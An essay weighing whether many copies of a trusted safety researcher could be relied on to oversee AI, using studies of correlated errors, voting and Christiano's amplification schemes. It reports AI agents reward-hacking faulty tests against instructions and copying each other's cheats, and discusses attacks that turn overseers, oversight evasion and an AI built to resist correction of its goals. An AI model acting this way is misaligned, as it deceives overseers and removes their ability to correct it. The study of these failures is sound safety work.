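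His argument is strongest against uploads that improve themselves. A copy that stays as clever as the researcher wouldn't need a superhuman police force, and something like her current supervision might be enough. But his point about locks applies to her as well. People designed locks for ordinary neighbours, most of whom would never steal anything.

Wyeth has an answer to the problem of a dangerous individual, though in giving it he concedes much of what Dearnaley says. A commenter described a charming and almost completely amoral chief executive he had met, and asked what would happen if somebody uploaded such a man. Wyeth replied that he wanted to upload more than ten different people, and perhaps everyone eventually. If some of them turned out to be sociopaths, the others would "band together and enforce norms, exactly like we do now." That might work if the others noticed in time and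 no upload had become much more powerful than the rest. It also requires uploads of different people, and if a company copied only the safety researcher, even a thousand uploads would all be copies of one person.

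## What happens when every copy has the same weakness?

Copies of one person can check each other's work, but how much this helps depends on why they fail. Christiano, whose plan needs a great many copies, expects that copies of himself would nearly always be corrigible, meaning honest and cooperative towards the people in charge and willing to be corrected by them. But he imagines that on one day in a million he might feel an irresistible urge to destroy the world. If one copy in a group of ten felt that urge, the other nine could overrule it. If all ten read a clever argument that could persuade him to sabotage the group, however, they would all be persuaded and none would object.

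The urge is a random lapse, which affects one instance by chance and probably wouldn't recur if the guardians reran the situation. The argument causes an input-driven failure, which a particular situation reliably produces in every instance that encounters it. The safety researcher is prone to both. If she happens to misread a figure in a table, a second instance will probably read it correctly, but if she trusts a bad test because she invented it, the second instance will trust it too.

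### Three copies and a vote

Reliability amplification means combining several agents so that random lapses become rarer. Christiano's plan needs it because splitting a job among copies creates more chances for something to go wrong. If ten copies each write part of an answer and one bad part ruins the whole, a 1% chance of failure per copy makes almost 10% of answers bad.

He suggests giving each decision to three instances. They talk it over, and each proposes an action. Each then votes for every proposal it approves of, and the proposal with the most votes wins, with ties broken at random.

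If two instances have gone bad, they can outvote the third, but this is rare. The procedure is useful mainly when exactly one has gone bad. Picking one of the three proposals at random would then choose the bad one a third of the time, and the group would fail as often as a single copy. To do better, the two good instances have to recognise a bad proposal more often than they would by chance. If they always recognise it, the group fails only when at least two of the three lapse. When each lapses with probability *p*, the chance of this is

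3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³.

For *p* = 1%, the group fails about 0.03% of the time, less than a thirtieth as often as one copy. Now suppose the researcher's failures are input-driven, and she always fails on 1% of inputs and never on the rest. All three instances fail on the same inputs, so the group's failure rate is still 1%, as it would be for a group of a thousand.

Many mistakes fall between these extremes, because she may get a hard question wrong only some of the time. If she is wrong more often than right on a certain kind of question, voting makes things worse. If she gets such a question wrong 60% of the time, a majority of three copies gets it wrong 65% of the time, and a majority of 101 copies about 98% of the time.

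Even against random lapses, Christiano's procedure works only if the good instances can agree. He imagines a decision with 99 good answers and one bad one, where each agent picks an answer at random and can't convince the others. Nothing then distinguishes the bad answer from the good ones, and the group can't get its failure rate below 1%. Copies of one person should agree more easily than strangers, because they judge by the same standards. A long task also requires a shared plan. If the group follows one instance's private plan and that instance goes bad halfway through, the other two won't know how to continue.

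The agents must also have roughly equal abilities, a condition that identical copies easily meet. Two ordinary people who debate a malicious superintelligence will probably lose, even though they have two votes to its one. The procedure also leaves each instance less time to think about its own proposal, because it has to criticise two others.

Research on fingerprint examiners gives some idea of how many of a careful expert's mistakes come from chance and how many from the input. In *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012) gave 72 examiners some pairs of prints that they had judged about seven months earlier, without telling them so. In 8.8% of their original comparisons of prints from the same finger, these examiners had said the fingers were different. When retested on 226 of these errors, they repeated 68, or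 30%.

If the misses had been purely random, examiners would have repeated about 9% of them. They would have repeated all of them if the same prints always led an examiner to the same mistake. Most of the misses therefore look like lapses or close calls. A perfect copy might have caught around 70% of the misses, although two copies made from the same snapshot could be more alike than an examiner and her later self. Ulery and colleagues estimated that a different examiner would have caught 81%. The opposite mistake, declaring a match between prints from different fingers, was much rarer, and examiners repeated none of the four that the researchers retested.

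### A thousand people or a thousand copies

The same distinction applies to character. Suppose a company can hire 1,000 different people, each with a 1% chance of having some hidden flaw, or run 1,000 copies of one such person. It should expect ten flawed workers either way, but with the copies there is a 99% chance that none have the flaw and a 1% chance that all 1,000 do.

| | 1,000 different people | 1,000 copies of one person |
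|---|---|---|
| Expected number of flawed workers | 10 | 10 |
| Chance that at least one is flawed | 99.996% | 1% |
| Chance that more than half are flawed | practically zero | 1% |

Which workforce is safer depends on how many flawed workers it takes to cause a disaster. If one is enough, the copies are much safer. For example, suppose a single dishonest employee could sell an unreleased model to a thief. The company that hired 1,000 people would almost certainly employ somebody willing to do it, while the company with copies would have only a 1% chance of employing anyone who would.

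When causing harm takes many flawed workers, a workforce of different people is safer than one made of copies. Ten dishonest safety researchers among a thousand would struggle to get a dangerous model approved, because their 990 honest colleagues could object. If all thousand were copies of one dishonest researcher, there would be no honest colleague to object.

The comparison also assumes that flaws occur independently in different people. If the company recruited all 1,000 people from the same few laboratories, they might all hold the same mistaken belief.

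### How many opinions is that?

Suppose 1,000 reviewers all approve a model. How much we should trust their agreement depends on the correlation between their errors, ρ (rho). It is 0 if one reviewer's error doesn't help us predict whether another has erred, and 1 if they always err together.

Suppose each of *n* reviewers errs with probability *p*. If their errors were independent, the share of reviewers who err would vary from case to case with a variance of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. When every pair of reviewers has the same correlation ρ, the variance is larger:

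*p*(1 − *p*) × (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) / *n*.

*Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) obtains this by adding up the variance of each vote and the covariance of each pair. We can then ask how many independent reviewers would produce the same variance. The answer is the effective number of opinions:

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ).

With 1,000 reviewers and a ρ of 0.2, the effective number of reviewers is 1,000 ÷ 200.8, or about five. Hiring more reviewers hardly helps, because for any positive ρ the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ, as *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) points out.

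| Number of reviewers | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 3.6 | 1.8 | 1 |
| 100 | 50 | 4.8 | 2.0 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 1 |
| Upper limit | 100 | 5 | 2 | 1 |

For perfect copies that work separately, ρ depends on how much the chance of error varies between situations. If she is equally likely to slip in every situation, all her errors are random lapses and ρ is 0. If she always fails in some situations and never in others, ρ is 1. The fingerprint examiners fall in between. They repeated 30% of their misses, when chance alone would have produced about 9%, which implies a ρ of roughly 0.2. This estimate is crude, partly because it mixes examiners who missed many matches with others who missed few.

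*The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments* (van Dolder and van den Assem, 2018) examined repeated guesses by the same person. It analysed nearly 1.2 million entries in a competition run by Dutch casinos, in which visitors guessed how many objects were in a huge plastic champagne glass. Those who came closest shared €100,000, and many people guessed several times.

Averaging one person's guesses improved accuracy, but not by much. After the researchers removed the effect of learning, an unlimited number of guesses from one player would have been about as accurate as the average of guesses from one and a half different players. Averaging cancels the random noise in a person's guesses but not her tendency to guess high or low, and these tendencies varied about twice as much as the noise. Two-thirds of the variation therefore persisted from one guess to the next. If ρ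 is that share, the formula's upper limit is 1 ÷ ⅔, which is also one and a half.

A thousand copies of a player might do slightly better or worse than this. A player's guesses had a correlation above 0.8 when entered at the same time and about 0.5 when entered several weeks apart. Fresh copies can't see each other's guesses, so their guesses might differ more than a player's simultaneous guesses do. But the copies haven't had weeks of different experiences to change how they see the problem.

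The effective number also depends on what we want from the group. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) had 32 language models label short texts and compared them with groups of people. On one task, the models together matched about 2.3 people at reproducing how human opinion was divided, but about 4.2 in the variety of their errors. Reviewers can disagree in many ways while their average is still far from the truth.

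### Do different people make different mistakes?

Different people also tend to make the same mistakes to some extent, which makes copies look less bad by comparison. Engineers once hoped to make software extremely reliable by having separate teams write the same program and using the answer most versions gave. In 1986, Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* tested whether such programs fail independently.

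Researchers asked 27 students at two universities to each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile, and told them not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran all 27 on a million random inputs. Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time.

If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 127 inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Two or more actually failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed at once on two of those. About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is as good as comparing the angles, which isn't quite true when a computer rounds its numbers. Other students remembered only one of the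 two angles at which three points lie on a straight line.

The shared faults turned up at both universities, so the students hadn't simply learned the same bad habits from the same teachers. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are hard for everybody. They also suggest that ordinary testing may catch unusual mistakes and miss common ones, so careful people's remaining errors would be especially likely to coincide.

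In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They obtained 48 working programs from a variety of models and tools. Two or more programs failed on the same input in 429 cases, compared with 115 expected by chance. Many of the faulty programs contained the same geometrical mistake about the smallest circle that contains three points.

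Voting still helped. The average program failed 387 times in a million, while the average group of three failed 131 times. The worst program failed 10,469 times in a million, but no group of three failed more than 419 times. So voting protected well against one unusually bad program, but less well against a mistake that several good programs shared.

Different language models make many of the same mistakes on other tasks too. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models agreed on their errors more often, even when they came from different companies.

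In Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, so they were worth about 2.2 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have been unanimously wrong only about 0.02% of the time. "Wrong" here means they disagreed with most of 100 people, and on an ambiguous sentence the minority's answer may have been reasonable. By the same measure, Li and colleagues' 32 models were worth only about two votes.

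Kohli estimated that panels of ten people were worth between four and six independent votes on these tasks. People therefore seem more varied than language models, but still far from independent. In the 2015 casino competition, more than 160,000 people made over 400,000 guesses, and their combined estimate was 86% too high, even when the researchers used an average suited to lopsided guesses.

Replacing a thousand copies with a thousand strangers would therefore remove only some of the shared errors. The fingerprint study gives a rough idea of how many. Examiners repeated 30% of their own misses, while a different examiner would have made about 19% of them, and chance alone would predict 9%. So about half of the excess over chance came from prints that were hard for other examiners too. The rest came from differences between examiners, partly because some were less accurate than others.

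### When one copy sets an example

The correlations described so far arise even if the workers never communicate. Copies that read each other's work can also fail by following one copy's bad example. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on how this happens. They involved 20,111 AI agents, about four-fifths of which were instances of one model, GPT-5.6-luna.

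Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests of its program required a wrong answer, so every correct program failed. Agents had instructions not to get round the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An honest agent could submit a correct program that failed or report the faulty test, while a dishonest one could write a program that detected that test and gave the wrong answer it required.

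Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams, agents could read a record of what their teammates had submitted, and an automatic check marked a program as accepted whenever it passed the tests. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Rejecting the cheats reduced cheating but did not stop it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw a cheat in the record also cheated.

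Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the latest programs of six neighbours, without any labels. In each network, Vaid planted one agent that always cheated. Over the following rounds, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30%. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others.

A shared flaw that makes every copy fail on a certain input will do so even if the copies are kept apart. Vaid's agents had a different problem, because most of them would have followed the rule if separated. The guardians could therefore prevent this kind of spread by keeping the copies apart, but this wouldn't stop an argument that persuades each copy separately.

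But sameness can make bad examples more dangerous. Nearly every instance of the main model was willing to follow a cheat that had been accepted, so one agent's random lapse could become an input that makes nearly all the others fail. If each of 16 agents has a 7% chance of cheating on its own, the chance that at least one will is 69%, and a careless check could then accept that cheat and show it to the other 15.

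The danger also applies to Christiano's three instances, because they talk before they vote. Suppose each has a 1% chance of a random lapse. Exactly one will lapse about 2.9% of the time. If that one has more than a one in three chance of persuading at least one of the others, the group will fail more often than a single copy would. The guardians could reduce this risk by making each instance write down its proposal before it hears from the others.

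Some of Vaid's other results suggest further precautions. When an honest agent posted a warning in the team's chat and the record didn't show whether the cheat had been accepted, 20% of agents cheated. When the record already showed the cheat as accepted, 82% cheated despite the same warning. Bringing in a fresh agent also helped. Agents who had seen an accepted cheat cheated on 70% of new problems in the same conversation, compared with 32% for agents who had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the rates were 39% after an accepted cheat and 32% after an empty record. Guardians who restart copies from a snapshot would probably get some of this protection automatically.

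How far a bad example spreads depends on whom the company copies. When Vaid showed an accepted cheat to 84 instances of another model, Claude Opus 5.5, every one reported the faulty test. But Vaid notes that a different study found an earlier Claude model much more likely to copy cheats than a model from OpenAI, so which model copies cheats more may depend on the task. Nobody has run the experiment on copies of a person. If the researcher would report the faulty test whatever her colleagues did, a thousand copies of her would all report it.

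### Finding a flaw once

Flaws are easier to find in copies, because what the guardians learn about one instance is true of all the others from the same snapshot. Suppose a flaw has a 50% chance of showing up in each test. Ten tests, run on any of the instances, would detect it 99.9% of the time. To be equally sure about each of 1,000 different people, the guardians would need 10,000 tests.

The guardians can also test what kind of failure occurred. If an instance approves a dangerous model, they can put 100 fresh instances in exactly the same situation. If 95 of them also approve the model, the failure is input-driven, and the guardians should look for whatever in the situation caused it. If none do, it was probably a random lapse that a vote would have prevented.

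Many copies will also run into rare problems sooner than one person would. If each worker receives a certain kind of request that fools the researcher about once in 1,000 working days, she would meet it roughly every four years, but a thousand copies would together meet it about once a day. The guardians might then discover the weakness within a week and warn the other copies. This works only if somebody notices the failure and the copies don't all meet the request at once, so an attacker who understood this would send the same message to every copy on the same morning.

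Copies are also easier to repair. Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in their 27 programs, and even the same misunderstanding could take different forms. One program failed 231 times because of the mistake about straight lines, and another only 37 times. Each program needed its own correction, whereas one corrected snapshot could replace every copy.

A bad repair would spread just as widely. The guardians could try the new version on a few jobs first and keep the old snapshot as a backup, as software companies do with updates.

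If one human safety researcher turned out to have a serious blind spot, a company could take her off the work and leave it to her colleagues. But if copies of her were doing the work, they would all have the same blind spot, and the company would have to stop all of them or keep relying on them while it worked on a repair.

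## Can a group of copies be more trustworthy than the person?

If the blind spot shows only when a copy reads certain things, the company can also arrange the work so that no copy reads them. Voting can't protect copies that all read the same clever argument, but a group might be able to deal with the argument without any member reading all of it.

Security amplification is Christiano's term for combining several agents so that it becomes harder to find inputs that make the group fail. He defines an attack as a series of messages that makes a copy stop cooperating with the people it works for.

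### Splitting the question

His scheme rests on a guess that attacks on a careful person have to be complicated. Forty pages written specially for the safety researcher might turn her against her employer, but asking her when the First World War ended won't. If a group can break every complicated question into simple ones, and no simple question is an attack, then no copy will face an attack.

To say exactly what "complicated" means, Christiano imagines choosing questions at random, by any method he can think of that isn't actively evil. He might type random characters or ask about something in his own life. Half the time, he would pick a random question, imagine answering it, and choose one of the smaller questions that came up along the way. If µ(*Q*) is the chance that this process produces the question *Q*, then the complexity of *Q* is

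*k*(*Q*) = −log µ(*Q*).

Base-2 logarithms give the complexity in bits. A question with a one-in-a-million chance of turning up has a complexity of about 20 bits, and each further bit halves the chance.

Suppose somebody asks a group of copies whether the 1918 flu pandemic helped cause the Great Depression, a question the random process has a one in a billion chance of producing. The copy that receives it asks other copies four smaller questions: when the pandemic ended, when the Depression began, how many workers the pandemic killed, and how long economies take to recover from losing workers. It then combines the answers.

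The copy that has to say when the pandemic ended can't tell why anyone wants to know. The same question could come up in a discussion of vaccines or birth rates. If 1,000 questions, each as likely as the original, would lead to it, its own chance of turning up is at least

½ × 1,000 × 10⁻⁹ × ¼ = 1.25 × 10⁻⁷,

or one in eight million. The half is there because the process picks a smaller question half the time, and the quarter because this is one of four. Splitting has reduced the complexity from about 30 bits to at most 23.

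Splitting a question into pieces doesn't always help. A piece that could only have come from one question reveals that whole question and may be no simpler. When a question is split into *N* pieces, the formula guarantees an improvement only if at least 2*N* equally likely questions lead to the same piece. With 16 pieces, that means 32 questions, so each piece has to leave out about five bits of information about which question it came from.

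The guardians would have to test how simple a question must be to be safe. On this scale, Christiano's safe limit of somewhere between 10⁸ and 10³⁰ random messages is about 27 to 100 bits.

In a sample of 100 million random questions, the one about the end of the pandemic should appear about 12 times, while the one about the Depression would probably never appear. The guardians could therefore test the pieces thoroughly, though they could never test every question that somebody might build from them. If the group is harder to attack than one copy, the guardians could treat it as a single agent and build a group of groups. Christiano hopes that repeating this would make even the simplest successful attack too hard for a real attacker to find.

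### Reading without reading

Text from a stranger needs even more care. Christiano imagines an agent that fails badly whenever it reads, or merely thinks of, the phrase "not playing solitaire", and doesn't know it has this weakness. In a version of his scheme called meta-execution, each word of the stranger's sentence goes to a different copy, which answers questions about that word. Another copy works out from these answers that the sentence denies that somebody is doing something, so no copy has to read the whole sentence. The copies also randomly vary how they word their messages to each other, so the attacker can't easily steer one of them into thinking of the phrase.

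The forty-page argument is harder because somebody eventually has to judge it. Christiano would have each copy judge one step, such as whether a conclusion follows from two premises, without seeing the rest. The group would then review the record of those judgements and ask whether it was right to accept the argument. Christiano calls an argument unreasonably convincing if it persuades you but, once you understood how, you wouldn't think it should have.

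A sufficiently good deception could pass this test too. It might convince the copies, then convince them that they had been right to accept it, and so on at every level, so further checking would never expose it. Christiano found it hard to invent a bad argument like this and wasn't sure that one that passed every check would deserve to be called bad. His difficulty is somewhat reassuring, but he was looking for an argument that would fool him completely, and he might not recognize such an argument as bad.

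### What splitting costs

People can't split everything they know how to do into small tasks for copies. Wei Dai's example is translation. Someone who has learned French from thousands of sentences can translate a new one but can't explain how, and needs to see the whole sentence. If each copy sees only a word or two, the translation gets worse. Christiano admits that after enough splitting, the group may no longer know French at all and may only be able to offer suggestions like looking the word up in a dictionary.

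He accepts this drawback. The scheme in effect replaces the original person with an "impoverished overseer" who can answer only the billion or so most common questions. He hopes that enough of these overseers together could still reason their way to anything, and that they could cautiously consult the lost expertise as an outside source, but whether they could is an open question.

After twelve years of testing models, the safety researcher can probably tell from a long conversation that a model is behaving oddly before she can say what is odd about it. A copy of her that sees only one line at a time would have the same training but couldn't use it this way, which would be a serious loss.

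Dai also suggested comparing translation with corrigibility itself. If the researcher can't explain her sense of what it means to be helpful and to leave people in charge, splitting might lose that sense as well. The group would then be harder to corrupt but would have less of her good judgement.

### Honest parts and a dishonest whole

Yudkowsky grants that an exact copy of a good person would be as good as the person, but he doubts that copies put together in this way would stay good as a group. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* he borrows an example from the philosopher John Searle, who imagined an English speaker in a room following written rules for answering messages in Chinese. Searle argued that nothing there understands Chinese. Yudkowsky thinks the room as a whole might, but then the person inside has no say in what the room does. If the room orders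 dinner, for example, the person's own taste in food doesn't affect the order.

Christiano once described to Yudkowsky a group of people who each live for a single day and pass questions around, with nobody seeing the whole picture. Yudkowsky called it a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy". He argues that an agent's good intentions apply only to what the agent understands. A copy of the researcher can honestly sort a list of numbers without knowing that the work is helping to steal a model.

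Yudkowsky asked how such a group could do advanced work. If each member starts the day knowing only arithmetic and can learn only algebra before its time runs out that evening, how could the group invent a method of training neural networks that depends on calculus? He could only imagine the members carrying out the steps of a larger program that none of them understood, in which case their decency wouldn't affect what the program did.

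Christiano agreed that good parts don't guarantee a good whole, but replied that "unalignment isn't a thing that magically happens" and that something in the system has to push it towards bad results. He wants to start with agents that aren't searching for anything harmful, combine them in ways that add ability without adding such a search, and repeat. A commenter objected that even ordinary employees work against their employers' interests. Christiano answered that human employees have an entire evolutionary history pushing them to do so. This is a reasonable defence of groups made from simpler software, but it is weaker for a group of perfect copies, because the copied researcher has that history too.

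A group can also start pursuing goals by accident. Christiano gives the example of a copy that asks what the user wants, receives a description, and then asks what behaviour would best achieve it. Both questions sound harmless, but the group is now pursuing its own estimate of the user's wishes and might keep going when the user tells it to stop. To avoid this, he says, the person has to be sensible and also know which kinds of search are dangerous. He doesn't expect that to go well until researchers understand the subject better, so even the most trustworthy person in the company might not know enough.

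Yudkowsky's other objection applies if the group uses a powerful search, such as one that generates millions of candidate answers and keeps whichever one the members approve of most. He expected such a search to find answers that exploit the members' weaknesses, since people "are not secure systems". Christiano agreed with this as well. His scheme works only if the group can become more capable without such a search, which depends on how far people can break difficult thinking into pieces. He wanted to settle that by experiment.

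Training a system to imitate the group, instead of rewarding it for the group's approval, removes some of the danger. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) gives openly subjective ratings for both approaches. It rates a system that imitates a group in Christiano's way "high" for its ability to exploit the AI helpers that train it but "low" for its incentive to do so, with a medium overall risk. Systems that learn from a model of what people approve of are rated "medium" for ability and "high" for incentive, with a high overall risk.

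An attacker might be able to misuse the group without corrupting any of the copies. One commenter on Christiano's work pointed out that a group flexible enough to answer general questions can probably carry out any computation. A message could therefore be a disguised program, which the copies might run for the attacker one harmless-looking step at a time. William Saunders, who had discussed the idea with the commenter, added that copies which see less are less likely to notice. Splitting the work could therefore make the group more dangerous even if it makes each copy safer.

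How much a group of copies can do may depend on how much each one sees. Christiano thought that 100,000 scientists working for a week each, one after another, could probably match one scientist working for a year on something like brain uploading. The commenter he was arguing with found that plausible, because each scientist could spend a day or two learning what the others had discovered and still have time to add to it. But the commenter doubted that ten million scientists with ten minutes each could match one scientist's week, unless they acted as "human transistors", switching signals they didn't understand. An afternoon, which falls between a week and ten minutes, would give the researcher's copy time to understand a good deal, but also time to read a persuasive argument.

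### What became of the idea

Dai later asked why people hardly ever discussed security amplification. He had searched the forum LessWrong and found one passing reference in three years. Someone replied that it sounded like building a bureaucracy out of well-behaved agents, and that such a bureaucracy wouldn't necessarily behave well. By then, Christiano had added a note to his original proposal saying that the basic approach still seemed plausible but that meta-execution clearly couldn't work on its own.

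Ought (2020), a research organisation that studied how to divide up thinking, ran experiments using short arguments it had built for true and false claims about film reviews. Each participant judged one step of an argument without seeing the review or the other steps. Participants did no better than chance when they judged only the main claim. They did better when they also judged the supporting steps, one or two levels down, because they could often spot an implausible step in the argument for a false claim. Ought concluded that people could use the method to tell some valid arguments from invalid ones.

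An attacker would be interested in the invalid arguments that got through. A film review is also much easier to understand than a dangerous model, and the participants had no special training in resisting manipulation, so we can infer little from the results about a group of careful experts either way.

Owain Evans announced the results on LessWrong, where a reader later asked what had happened to the work and what that implied for similar schemes. One critic said in 2025 that Ought had tried roughly this and that it "did not work at all". He thought anyone who had dealt with a large organisation could have predicted that. Another commenter had earlier defended the experiments, saying that Ought chose very hard tasks, such as solving the hardest exercise in a textbook with people who hadn't read the book. He argued that failure on such tasks wouldn't show that splitting can't work, though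 success would have been strong evidence that it does.

### Copies of different people

The company could also copy a colleague who thinks differently from the researcher, instead of hiding dangerous inputs from her copies. An argument that fools her might not fool the colleague.

In 2025, AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer imagined an AI that simulates Yudkowsky doing three months of work. Several of these simulations would together build and check one that could do six months, and so on until the last could do decades. Small errors might accumulate, so he suggested keeping a varied population of simulations that would "break in slightly different ways" and could notice and repair each other's faults. He didn't know whether they would succeed.

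Clymer's simulations were all meant to be Yudkowsky, so they would differ only because of copying errors. If a company instead made perfect copies of several people, the copies would differ because the people themselves do. How much those differences make the group more trustworthy depends on what the company lets each copy do alone.

If one dishonest person is enough to release a model, copying more people adds to the danger, just as hiring more people does. If everyone must agree to a release, each added person reduces the danger. Suppose the company copies three people, each with an independent 1% chance of some hidden dishonesty. If all three must approve a release, the chance that dishonest people can force it through is one in a million, but a single dishonest or stubborn person can block every release. For a safety team, wrongly blocking a release is probably better than wrongly allowing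 one.

Mixed groups are also harder to fool, provided everyone reads the same message. If one message in 1,000 would fool the researcher and, independently, one in 1,000 would fool her colleague, only one in a million would fool both. An attacker with snapshots of both would need about three million attempts for a 95% chance of fooling them with the same message. If he could send each of them a different message, he would need only about 3,000 attempts on each. The company should therefore make sure its reviewers see the same evidence.

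The assumption that the copies err independently is the weak point in these figures. If there is a one in 200 chance that everyone in the field is wrong about a certain test, the group's risk of being wrong about it is at least 0.5%, however many people in the field the company copies.

Yudkowsky gave an example of this when he questioned Clymer's plan. He supposed that in 2020 the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy wanted an AI that would tell it honestly whether its expectation of human-level AI around 2050 came from people agreeing with each other. The foundation could train the AI only on its own writing, and whenever it held an essay contest to find out what it was getting wrong, the judges gave the prize to somebody who reassured them that AI was even less dangerous than the foundation thought. Yudkowsky asked how it could ever get an AI with better opinions than its own. He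 meant the example to be awkward for its target, but any group of experts who hire and read each other could have the same problem.

Choosing people from different fields and countries would help, and so would including somebody who thinks the company shouldn't exist. But such a group might argue for weeks about whether a model is safe, and its members might not be able to judge each other's work. They would also share the weaknesses that nearly everybody has. All of them would get tired, and perhaps all would be susceptible to flattery.

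When one member notices that another has gone wrong, somebody has to decide what to do about it. A commenter told Clymer that every such plan seemed to fail at this step. If developers train an AI system whenever they catch it scheming, they may only teach it to scheme better. Another commenter suggested using the lie detector, or whatever else had caught the scheming, only to choose between systems trained in different ways, so that training wouldn't teach them to evade it.

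This suits copies of people rather well, because the guardians don't have to correct a person who turns out to be dishonest. They can stop running her copies and continue with the others. But rejecting one candidate after another, like repeated vetting, may favour people who are merely good at passing the checks.

### A safer place to think

Dai's approach improves the group's surroundings rather than the group itself. He describes an "idealised human" as an emulated person living in a familiar, safe and supportive virtual world with other people for company. The person wouldn't face situations that experience hadn't prepared them for, and no powerful outsider could reach and manipulate them.

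Suppose 95% of what the researcher reads at work is ordinary, and she seriously misjudges one item in 10,000. The other 5% is so strange that she seriously misjudges one item in 100. Overall, she misjudges about six items in 10,000, and more than four-fifths of those mistakes come from the strange material. A copy that read only ordinary material would make about a sixth as many mistakes per item, but the company probably wanted a safety researcher because of the strange material.

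Shah raised a similar worry, saying he would often trust real people who were in a situation over idealised people reasoning about it from far away. His example was the journalist Christopher Hitchens, who thought waterboarding was an acceptable way to interrogate prisoners, then let somebody do it to him and quickly changed his mind. Hitchens must have known beforehand that it was unpleasant, but the experience taught him something he hadn't been able to learn by thinking.

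Christiano and Dai replied that idealised people could choose to have such experiences, and would differ from the rest of us mainly in having them when they felt ready. Shah accepted this and withdrew the objection. The answer works best when the people have plenty of time. A copy with one afternoon to decide whether to release a model can't wait until it feels ready to look at what the model did.

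Christiano mentioned two odd problems that others thought idealised people might have. A person in a virtual world might work out that she was probably in a simulation and start to behave differently. If she were selfish, she might also look after herself instead of the original person whose interests she was supposed to consider. Another commenter stressed that the people would still have all their old vulnerabilities, which could show again as soon as somebody took them out of the safe setting.

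Dai suggested building an AI whose final goal was to do whatever a group of idealised humans would decide after all the reflection they wanted. He didn't propose running emulations of them, because he thought that would take far too much computing power, at least at first. Meanwhile the AI would learn from ordinary people, as the best available guide to what the idealised ones would decide. If the ordinary people became corrupt, the AI might eventually be able to do without them.

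Dai said that for this to work, the AI would have to resist attempts by the real people to change its final goal, because they might already be corrupt in a way it couldn't detect. Such a system wouldn't be corrigible in the sense Christiano wants. It would be better protected against bad guardians, but good guardians couldn't correct it if it had the wrong idea of what idealised humans would want.

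The researcher's company could try a less ambitious version by keeping a few copies of her in comfortable surroundings, with time to think and colleagues they trusted, and letting them make the important decisions. Other copies would read the dangerous material and send them short reports. Omissions in those reports could still affect the sheltered copies' decisions, and so could whoever chose what they could read. Dai's idealised people would decide for themselves when to look outside, but on the company's server the guardians could stop the copies from doing so.
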